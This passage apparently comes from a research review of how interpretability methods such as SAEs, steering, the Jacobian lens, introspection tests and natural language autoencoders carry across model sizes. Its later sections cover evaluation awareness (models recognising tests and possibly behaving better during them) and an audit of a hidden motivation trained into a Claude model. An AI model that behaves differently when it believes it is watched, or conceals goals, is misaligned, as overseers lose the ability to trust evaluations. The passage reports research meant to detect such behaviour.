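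Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning model with one trillion parameters, was mainly an engineering achievement. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire collected activations from one layer for three billion tokens in a single night. The compressed activations took up 33 terabytes. Goodfire then trained an SAE on them and used its features to change the model's chain of thought while the model was writing it.

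Goodfire's work shows that researchers can train and use a sparse autoencoder on a trillion-parameter model, but it provides much less evidence about how features change with size. Goodfire showed a selection of features and their effects. Comparing the model with a smaller one would require measurements such as reconstruction error, the share of features with a clear meaning, and how reliably the features change the output.

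### Why steering R1 was different

Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature while a model runs to change what it writes. Goodfire found two differences between R1 and the ordinary models it had worked with.

The first was timing. Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but this failed with R1. Goodfire had to wait until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's chains of thought in English begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in training that R1 treats them as part of the prompt. This is supported by the position of some tokens with unusually high activations, which normally occur at the start of a response but here occurred near the end of the opening.

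The second difference was in how R1 responded to very strong steering. Strengthening a feature for dogs in an ordinary model makes it write more and more about dogs until the text stops making sense. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour at high strengths, and became incoherent only when Goodfire increased the strength further. Goodfire's tentative explanation is that reasoning models learn to detect and correct their own confusion, but it had not yet tested this or checked systematically how often the effect occurs.

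Both effects could distort a comparison between model sizes. Researchers who steered every model from the first token, or at one fixed strength, might conclude that a feature had lost its influence in the largest model when they had only steered too early or too hard. To avoid this, they would have to try several starting points and strengths in each model.

It is also unclear whether R1's size contributes to these effects. Goodfire attributes them to training for reasoning. DeepSeek also released smaller Qwen and Llama models that it trained on R1's outputs, which could help test whether size matters. If an 8B model trained this way also resists steering until after "Okay", size can't be the main cause.

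### Memory, multiple GPUs and shared services

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 70B model takes up 140 gigabytes, so Prakash and colleagues could run it on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B would need at least 11 just to hold its parameters. They used a version of the 405B model with 8 bits per parameter, which halves the memory. This also changes the activations slightly, which adds another small difference between the two models.

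The 405B experiments ran on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that hosts large open models and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. Researchers who use NDIF don't need to own the hardware, but they can study only the models it offers.

Working with many GPUs creates further problems. Each GPU usually computes only part of every layer, so none of them holds the complete activations until they combine their results. Goodfire recorded Kimi K2's residual stream at points where its eight GPUs had already combined theirs. The software that runs large models efficiently also packs unrelated texts together and splits long ones into pieces, so Goodfire had to track which text and position each vector came from. An SAE is hard to interpret without knowing what the model was reading.

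Tools for small models often fail at this scale for simple reasons, such as running out of memory. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) tested an existing program for the logit lens, which ran out of memory on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each layer, the program ran the model again and calculated a score for every word in the vocabulary. Desai and colleagues instead saved the activations during a single run and converted them to words afterwards. This increased the speed on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.6 to about 25 tokens per second and made the method usable at 70B.

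Saving activations is manageable for a few prompts. Desai and colleagues estimate that one type of activation from all 80 layers of a 70B model takes about 2 gigabytes for a text of 1,500 tokens. Training SAEs requires far more text. If Goodfire had recorded 60 layers of Kimi K2 instead of one, it would have needed about 2,000 terabytes of storage.

Finding circuits is harder still, because activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Testing every attention head on 80 prompts takes about 11,500 runs in GPT-2 small but 1.3 million in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,128 heads. Each run also takes thousands of times as much compute in the larger model. Researchers therefore tend to use coarser methods on larger models, such as swapping the whole residual stream at one layer. A mechanism could seem simpler in the largest model only because researchers have examined it less closely.

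### What changes when a model has experts

Almost all the largest open models are MoE models, so researchers have to choose which part of them to compare with the MLPs of a dense model. The obvious choice is the individual expert. If one expert handled chemistry and another French, researchers could learn a lot just from seeing which experts the router picks for each token.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that someone who looked only at the router's choices could miss much of the specialisation among a model's neurons. In six MoE models of up to 35B parameters, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to texts of a particular kind, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. The neurons were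 thus fairly specialised, but many experts contained neurons for several subjects.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic about experts in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained probes for 58 concepts in 12 models and found that single neurons in experts represented the concepts more clearly than neurons in dense models did. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. The researchers describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

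This advantage may come partly from having more candidates to choose from, as in the search for single neurons in Pythia. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert in any layer and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to it. A dense model has only one MLP per layer.

MoE routing also complicates interventions. Inserting an activation from another prompt can change which experts are active in later layers, and this may change the output even if the inserted activation plays no direct part in the mechanism. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with the routing held fixed. SAEs trained on the residual stream avoid part of the problem because their input includes the combined output of all the active experts, but they don't show which expert produced a feature.

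### The largest open models

As of December 2026, the largest open models are Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters each, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 26 July. For each token, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the same total size for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Mistral Large 4, whose weights came out in October, has one trillion (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

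No detailed studies of K3's internals seem to have appeared yet. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Even at 4 bits, it needs 18 such GPUs.

K3's design may be a bigger obstacle than its size. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) describes two changes that affect standard interpretability methods. The first is that K3's layers give different weights to the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, whereas Chinchilla's layers simply add their outputs to the residual stream. Researchers would have to account for these weights because they affect how much a component's output influences the answer.

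The other change is that three out of four attention layers in K3 keep a memory of fixed size, which they update as the model reads, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Researchers identified name mover heads and Chinchilla's correct letter heads by checking which tokens the heads attend to, but the fixed-memory layers have no such pattern. K3 might carry out lookbacks in its remaining attention layers, or it might store the same information in the memory and retrieve it in another way. The results from Llama don't show which is more likely.

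K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so comparing them can't show the effects of size. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with reinforcement learning and replacing some of its attention layers (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The comparison could show what these changes do. K3's closest smaller relative is probably Kimi Linear, an experimental model with 48 billion parameters and the same kind of memory. K3 is 58 times as large, with nothing in between.

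### A point or a trend

One clear counterexample in a large model is enough to refute a general claim, such as a prediction from smaller models that every large model tracks beliefs with lookbacks. A successful prediction is also some evidence for the claim, especially if it was specific and researchers made it before looking. "The 405B model will answer 'beer' after this swap" is a much riskier prediction than "the 405B model will represent the characters somewhere".

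A single model can't show how a mechanism depends on size. R1 and Llama 3 70B differ in size, developer, training data, architecture and training for reasoning, and any of these could explain why they respond differently to steering. If researchers found a feature in Kimi K2 that they had never seen in a smaller model, they couldn't tell whether it first appears at 10 billion parameters or at 500 billion, or whether it depends on size at all.

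To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers need smaller models from the same family, which most of the models above lack. Llama 3.3 exists only at 70B, Moonshot has released no smaller versions of K2 Thinking, and the smaller R1 models come from other families. Llama 3.1 is the best candidate. Its 8B model answers 72% of the simpler belief stories correctly, so researchers could already run the same swaps on those stories at all three sizes.

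## Frontier-model findings looked for in smaller open models

Researchers can also test the inference in reverse, by taking something a developer has found in a frontier model and looking for it in open models of different sizes. If it is missing below a certain size, models smaller than that could not have revealed it. If small models have it too, researchers could have learned something true about the frontier model by studying them. The main cases so far come from Anthropic's work on Claude.

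### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which the brain processes most information unconsciously, and only a small part enters a "workspace" where it is available for speech and reasoning. The paper looks for representations in Claude that are available for speech and reasoning in the same way. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

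Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the same directions as the output layer. The J-lens instead measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the last layer, on average:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂*h*<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> ], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

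Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. The lens then reads an activation as

lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>)),

where *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. If *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

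In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number was in the text.

### Swapping concepts in Claude

The J-lens gives each word a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can also use it to replace one concept with another. In one example, Claude was about to name soccer as the sport it had thought of. Anthropic measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. Claude then answered "rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

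These J-lens directions seem to matter more for what Claude reports than their size would suggest. Anthropic split ordinary concept vectors into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swaps using it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps using the remainder scaled to the same strength.

The workspace also seems to be separate from more automatic processing. When Anthropic replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish text, Claude named French as the language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue the text.

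In the paper, Anthropic asked Claude models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text, and the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. Anthropic doesn't give the models' sizes, as with its comparison of languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't extend the trend to smaller models. The paper leaves open whether models far below the frontier have a workspace.

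### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic shared a draft with Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several experiments on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B, and the results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

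| Experiment | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the word the model is about to report | Usually changes the report | Weak positive effect |
| Hold a concept in mind while copying text | Concept appears in the lens | Moderate success |
| Group layers by similarity | A clear band of workspace layers | Two or three overlapping bands |
| Recognise concepts across languages | Works | Works |
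| Swap the middle step of a two-step fact | Works better than swapping the answer | Works less well than swapping the answer |
| Plan a rhyme | Swaps change the words before the rhyme | Failed |
| Silent arithmetic | Intermediate results appear in order | Failed |

The most informative difference between the Claude and Qwen results is on two-step facts. To complete "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first identify France and then recall Paris. If researchers replace "France" with "Italy" and the answer becomes "Rome", the model seems to use the country as a middle step. But the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be similar, in which case the swap could change the answer directly. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the capital worked better,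 so the experiment doesn't show that Qwen uses the middle step. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy to require a middle step.

Nanda attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to either experimental error or Qwen being a weaker model. The team had to write new test questions that Qwen could answer, and spent little time improving them. They also averaged the lens over only 25 prompts, but this probably made little difference, since Anthropic found that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000.

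The replication also shows how a model's vocabulary limits what the lens can find. Each J-lens direction corresponds to a single token, and Qwen's vocabulary has Chinese tokens for whole phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as puns and crossword clues, the lens often showed tokens meaning "what does it mean". When the team steered Qwen away from these tokens, it recognised puns and rhymes less often. A model without such tokens might do the same thing internally without the lens showing it. Comparisons between families with different tokenizers could therefore show differences unrelated to size.

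Repeating the tests across a full scaling series would take little compute. Nanda's team also made a rough lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in about an hour on eight GPUs, and it seemed to work reasonably well, though they did little checking. Neuronpedia has since added ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families to *Jacobian lens*, its online version of the tool.

### Five models below two billion parameters

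An independent researcher looked for the workspace in much smaller models: two sizes of GPT-2, two post-trained Qwen3 models, and the base version of the larger Qwen3. The researcher fitted a separate lens to each model on 100 documents and set the success criteria in advance. For two-step questions that a model answered correctly, the researcher checked whether the middle step could be read with the lens and whether swapping it produced the expected new answer.

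| | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 90 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 28 | 37 |
| Middle step readable | 5 of 7 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 26 of 37 |
| Swap gave the new answer | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 18 of 37 |

Swaps worked in 32 of 73 cases in the Qwen3 models but in none of 22 in GPT-2. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If swaps worked equally often in GPT-2, the probability of all 22 failing would be about three in a million. The base model's result shows that this part of the workspace doesn't require post-training.

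The researcher concludes that the workspace depends on modern pretraining and not on size. The claim about size is too strong, because the five models don't form a scaling series. The larger GPT-2 model in the study has 355 million parameters and the smallest Qwen3 model has 600 million, so every model with successful swaps is larger than every model without them. A size threshold between these two would produce the same results. OpenAI also released GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and testing these would be an easy way to separate the two explanations.

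General ability is a less likely explanation. Swaps never worked in GPT-2 355M, even though it answered more of the questions than Qwen3 0.6B. Within Qwen3, the success rate was almost the same at 0.6B (38%) and 1.7B (39%), but the 38% is based on only eight questions.

The lens itself may also have failed on GPT-2. In another independent test, the J-lens did worse than the simpler logit lens at all 11 layers examined in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for reading, because a swap also inserts any error in the direction. This would fit GPT-2's results, where the middle step was readable in 13 of 22 cases but swapping it never worked.

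All five models failed the test of verbal report. Each model had to think of something from a category and then name it, and the study checked whether the lens showed the answer before the model gave it. The lens did so in at most one of 14 categories for each model. The researcher takes this to mean that small models can't report what is in their workspace, even when they have one. But the study looked for the answers in the middle of the network, whereas in Claude the chosen word became clearest near the end of the workspace layers. The small models may have settled on their answers in layers after those the study examined.

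Fine-tuning can change how a workspace behaves even if it doesn't create one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied Ouro 2.6B, a model that passes text through the same layers several times. In the original model, the lens showed which language a passage was written in mainly when the task required it. In a version fine-tuned for reasoning, the lens showed the language whether or not it was relevant. A series therefore shouldn't mix original and fine-tuned models.

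### Detecting injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) introduced a test of whether models can detect changes to their own activations. The researcher computes a vector for a concept, adds it to the model's activations, and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. To pass, the model has to report an injection and name the concept. Control trials without an injection measure how often the model falsely reports one.

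According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials, with almost no false reports. In some successful trials, Claude reported the injection before writing anything about the concept. If an injected ocean vector had first made it write about the ocean, it could have inferred from its own text that something was odd. Lindsey cautions that other details in these answers, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

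Other researchers have reproduced detection in open models, but it is less clear that the models are introspecting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a 22B Mistral model whose answers to questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" were also affected by injection. A model that becomes more likely to answer "yes" to everything will seem to detect injections. But the same model did better than chance on a version of the test that didn't require a yes or no, so a bias toward "yes" can't be the whole explanation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models which pass the test can't reliably distinguish a change in their activations from a matching change in the prompt, so they may only detect that something is unusual.

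### The Qwen2.5 series from 0.5B to 32B

The most complete scaling series on this question comes from an independent project that tested six post-trained Qwen2.5 models. The project injected vectors for silence, fear, celebration and the ocean at several layers and strengths, and an automated judge scored 24,600 trials. The main measure is the share of injection trials a model passed minus the share of control trials it failed.

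| Model | Injection trials passed | Control trials failed | Difference (points) | Refusals | Difference without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5% | 56.2% | −34.8 | 19.8% | not given |
| 1.5B | 26.1% | 38.9% | −12.8 | 19.5% | +13.2 |
| 3B | 33.9% | 5.5% | +28.4 | 3.5% | not given |
| 7B | 39.8% | 8.5% | +31.3 | 3.1% | not given |
| 14B | 42.4% | 1.4% | +41.1 | 0.2% | not given |
| 32B | 15.9% | 64.6% | −48.8 | 43.9% | +20.0 |
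| 32B Coder | 59.7% | 1.2% | +58.5 | 0.0% | +58.5 |

From 0.5B to 14B, the difference rises at every step, mostly because false reports become rarer. The 0.5B model often wrote vivid descriptions of strange sensations, but it also did so in more than half of the control trials. The score drops sharply at 32B because that model often replied that, as an AI, it has no thoughts or feelings, and the judge counted every such reply as a failure.

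According to the project, post-training hides the 32B model's ability, and detection improves with model size up to 32B. The first claim is well supported, since the model made almost no false reports when it didn't refuse. The second depends on which 32B model is in the series. Even without refusals, the ordinary 32B model scores +20.0, below the 3B model. Only the Coder version, which Alibaba trained further on code, continues the upward trend. Alibaba also released Coder versions of the smaller Qwen2.5 models, so the right comparison would be between Coder models at every size.

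Leaving out refusals can also bias the result. The 32B model refused in 58% of injection trials at the weakest injection strength and in none at the strongest, while its refusal rate in control trials stayed at about 65%. The remaining trials therefore include a disproportionate number of strong injections, which may be easier to detect or may disrupt the model's answers. The falling refusal rate shows that the vector affected the model's behaviour, but this could happen without the model noticing the injection.

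Much of the signal also came from a single concept. Averaged across the 3B, 7B and 14B models, the difference was 66 points for silence, compared with an average of 24 for the other three concepts, including 17 for the ocean. With only four concepts, choosing different ones could have made the curve much higher or lower. If the vector was still active while the models wrote their answers, it could have produced text about silence directly, which the judge might have wrongly counted as detection. *Latent Introspection* avoids this problem by injecting the concept only while the model processes an earlier turn of the conversation.

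The 32B Coder passed 60% of injection trials, three times the rate of Claude Opus 4, but the absolute scores can't be compared because the projects used different concepts, prompts and judges. In a 32B Qwen model, *Latent Introspection* raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% just by changing the instructions and background information in the prompt. It cites other work in which detection was less sensitive to the prompt in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. If some models in a series need more explanation than others, using the same prompt for all of them could create a trend or hide one.

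*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested many more concepts, using 1,000 vectors per model. It covered three Llama models from 1B to 8B and three Gemma 4 models, and every model above 1B did better than chance. When the Gemma models compared the strengths of injections of more complex concepts, accuracy rose with model size, from about 85% to 90% and then 95%. This agrees with the rise in Qwen2.5, but the smallest size at which detection works may depend on the task.

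The largest Gemma model in that series is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, of which only 4 billion are active per token, about as many as in the middle model. If size caused the rise from 90% to 95%, the cause must be the additional stored parameters rather than more computation per token. The 8B Llama model also comes from a different release than the two smaller ones.

### Natural language autoencoders

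Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, describes a way to translate activations into ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The score is

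FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction of the activation *h* and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average.

Anthropic used the method to check whether Claude suspects it is being tested without saying so. On a popular coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude thought it was being evaluated in 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In another test, automated auditors tried to discover a hidden motivation that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it.

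Anthropic released autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each of which reads one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The score is 0.752 for Qwen 7B (model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft), 0.763 for Gemma 27B (*nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*) and 0.80 for Llama 70B (*kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av*, Featherless, 2026). It rises by only about 0.05 across a tenfold increase in size. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, no higher than those of the open models.

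These scores depend on how much a model's activations vary around their average, so small differences between them mean little. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an independent autoencoder for Gemma 4, scores about 51–55% against a baseline error of 0.627. A reconstruction error of 0.30 gives a score of 52% against that baseline, but would give 70% against a baseline error of 1. The three scores also come from three different model families.

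The quality of the descriptions seems to differ more with model size than the scores do. One independent evaluation tested three of the models on competition mathematics problems, using the descriptions at the last position before the answer. The descriptions for Gemma 27B and Llama 70B were similar in quality and much better than those for Qwen 7B, but neither set reliably revealed the answer or the method. For the easier problems that Qwen solved, only 10 of 39 reconstructions were better than a constant vector. Much of this error was the same for every problem, and after a simple correction most of the reconstructions were better than the constant vector. Some of Qwen's poor result therefore came from how its autoencoder handled this kind of text.

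All four autoencoders work for simpler content. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of token positions, depending on the model and the word. When models with different secret words had processed identical text, another model's word appeared in the descriptions at most 2.8% of the time. The descriptions must therefore have contained information from the activations, not just guesses based on the prompt.

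Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. A state that seems to represent "this is a test" might instead represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, and either description could help the reconstructor equally. This makes it harder to compare models of different sizes, because a larger model could write more fluent and plausible descriptions and get a better reconstruction score without explaining its activations more accurately.

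### Do newer tools work better on larger models?

Some researchers suspect that clean structure is easier to find in larger models. Their evidence is that the J-lens and natural language autoencoders seem to give better results on Claude than on Qwen 27B or Llama 70B. This may be because more capable models do more reasoning before they write anything. If a model can't do a two-step calculation silently, there is no intermediate result for the lens to find.

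Alternatively, the tools may work best on the models researchers used to develop them. Anthropic chose its prompts, layers and tests while working with Claude, and experiments with unclear results were less likely to become main findings. If so, the findings should be somewhat weaker in any other model, whatever its size. The Mary-and-John circuit weakened from a smaller model to a larger one. It was clear in GPT-2 small, where researchers discovered it, but less clear in GPT-2 medium.

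In natural language autoencoders, the verbalizer is also built from the model under study, so Claude's descriptions may be better than a smaller model's because Claude writes better, even if its activations are no easier to interpret. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that a reader based on Qwen3 4B did better on the activations of larger models than verbalizers built from those models. A good reader therefore doesn't have to be as large as the model it reads, so researchers could use readers of one fixed size to compare models across a whole family.

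*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that the J-lens's signal weakened with the distance between the layer it reads and the layer it predicts. When the target layers were unevenly spaced, this weakening alone made the model's workspace appear to fill up as processing went on. The middle of a 64-layer model is 32 layers from the end, compared with 14 in a 28-layer model, so the lens may work less well in the deeper model at the same relative depth.

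On present evidence, the tuning explanation is at least as plausible as the size explanation. Nanda's replication used unrefined test questions as well as a weaker model, and the reconstruction scores are hardly better for larger models. A fairer test would use the dense Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, with questions matched to each model's ability and equal effort spent adjusting the tool at each size. Researchers could also develop a new tool entirely on the smallest model and then apply it unchanged to the others. If its results became clearer with size, tuning could not explain the improvement.

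## What a handful of model sizes can establish

Two studies tested whether larger models distinguish more clearly between a test and real use, which is called evaluation awareness. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. The studies used almost the same method but reached different conclusions about the effect of size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reported that the measured signal of this awareness grows as a power law from 0.27B to 70B parameters, meaning that each doubling in size multiplies it by the same factor. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) measured more sizes per family and found no such law.

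### The same method on different models

Both studies built their probes from 203 contrasting examples. In one, a question about whether the model is aware of an ongoing evaluation is followed by either an answer that fits a test or one that fits normal use. At every layer, the studies used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer to score 400 different prompts, some typical of tests and some of real use. They measured how well each probe separated the two kinds of prompt with AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, and kept the result from the best layer. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Manek also asked each model directly which kind of prompt it was given.

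| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of the best layer | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
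| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

In Gemma 2, the share of correct answers and the AUROC both fall with each increase in model size, so the larger models do worse on two quite different measures. Qwen2.5 shows no steady trend on either.

Chaudhary and colleagues report using 15 models but list only ten for the fit: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. They also tested several Qwen2.5 models, which may account for the rest, but left them out of the main analysis because Qwen models may have been trained on evaluation data. According to their appendix, the signal in the Qwen models did not rise with size, so leaving them out makes the trend look more general than it is.

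Manek checked the test prompts for this kind of contamination. Given the first 60% of a question, none of the models could reproduce much of the rest, and the prompts were less predictable to every model than similar ones from the same benchmark. The models' training data could still have included text about AI evaluations in general, but these checks give no reason to exclude Qwen.

Manek's results don't directly refute the power law, because the main analyses of the two studies have no model in common. Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, not Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. The studies also score the probes differently. Chaudhary and colleagues use the distance from 0.5, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one with 0.8. Manek takes the highest AUROC and so ignores layers with a strong but reversed signal. Part of the fall in Gemma 2 could therefore come from signals that changed sign.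 This should be easy to check, because Manek published the code and the outputs.

Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the context more abstractly and make it available sooner. A simpler explanation is that the probes in the larger models may be detecting little more than a difference in vocabulary between the two kinds of prompt. By the study's definitions, the best layer in Qwen2.5 14B is the first of 48, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention. At that point the residual stream contains only the embeddings of individual tokens, so the probe can respond only to which words are in the prompt. At 32B the best layer is the second of 64, after a single layer of processing. Chaudhary and colleagues also found the best signal in layer 2 of that model, and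 in layer 3 of Gemma 3 27B, so their probes may be detecting mostly vocabulary too.

Other safety datasets have this problem. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested 14 public datasets with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. A change in layer position between model sizes is also weak evidence when each size has only one training run, since position varied even between Trott's retrained copies of one model.

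### What a line through three or six points predicts

A line fitted to a scaling series gives one predicted value for a larger model. A prediction interval shows how far off that value could be. Suppose that a researcher has measured *n* models and fitted a straight line to their scores against *x*, the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters in billions. For a new model at *x*<sub>0</sub>, the 95% interval is

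*ŷ*<sub>0</sub> ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*<sub>0</sub> − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)²).

Here *ŷ*<sub>0</sub> is the value of the line at *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x̄* is the average of the measured *x*<sub>i</sub>, and *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line, found by dividing the sum of their squared distances by *n* − 2 and taking the square root. The multiplier *t* allows for the uncertainty in *s* and is 2.8 for six sizes, 4.3 for four and 12.7 for three. The last term under the root grows with the square of the distance between *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x̄*, so the interval widens quickly outside the measured sizes.

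Applied to Manek's scores, the formula gives these results. The largest size is that of Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Models in the fit | Size predicted | Predicted AUROC | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 32B | 0.92 | 0.06 to 1.78 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 14B (five sizes) | 32B | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 32B (six sizes) | 2.8T | 0.72 | 0.44 to 1.01 | none |
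| Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | 2.8T | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.36 | none |

AUROC rises across the three smallest Qwen models, and extrapolating from those three alone predicts 0.92 at 32B, but the measured value was 0.730. The interval around the prediction covers almost every value an AUROC can take, which would have given a researcher good reason to doubt it.

With all six models, *x̄* is 0.641, the sum of squares is 2.174 and *s* is 0.047. The line falls by only 0.008 for each tenfold increase in size, so it predicts 0.723 at 2.8 trillion parameters, where *x*<sub>0</sub> is 3.447. The root is 2.19, and multiplying it by *s* and by 2.776, the exact *t*, gives a margin of 0.283. The prediction therefore ranges from 0.44, which is worse than guessing, to a perfect score. The 95% interval for the slope runs from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.08 per tenfold increase, so Manek's Qwen results are compatible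 with either a gradual rise or a gradual fall.

The formula can give too narrow an interval, as it does for Gemma 2. The three Gemma 2 points fit a line almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.9998), so *s* is tiny and the interval is narrow even with a multiplier of 12.7. Each point lies within 0.0015 of the line, although sampling error alone makes each score uncertain by about 0.027. Even if the true values lay exactly on a line, independent sampling errors would produce a fit this close only about one time in 20. Replacing *s* with the sampling error widens the interval to between 0.11 and 0.46.

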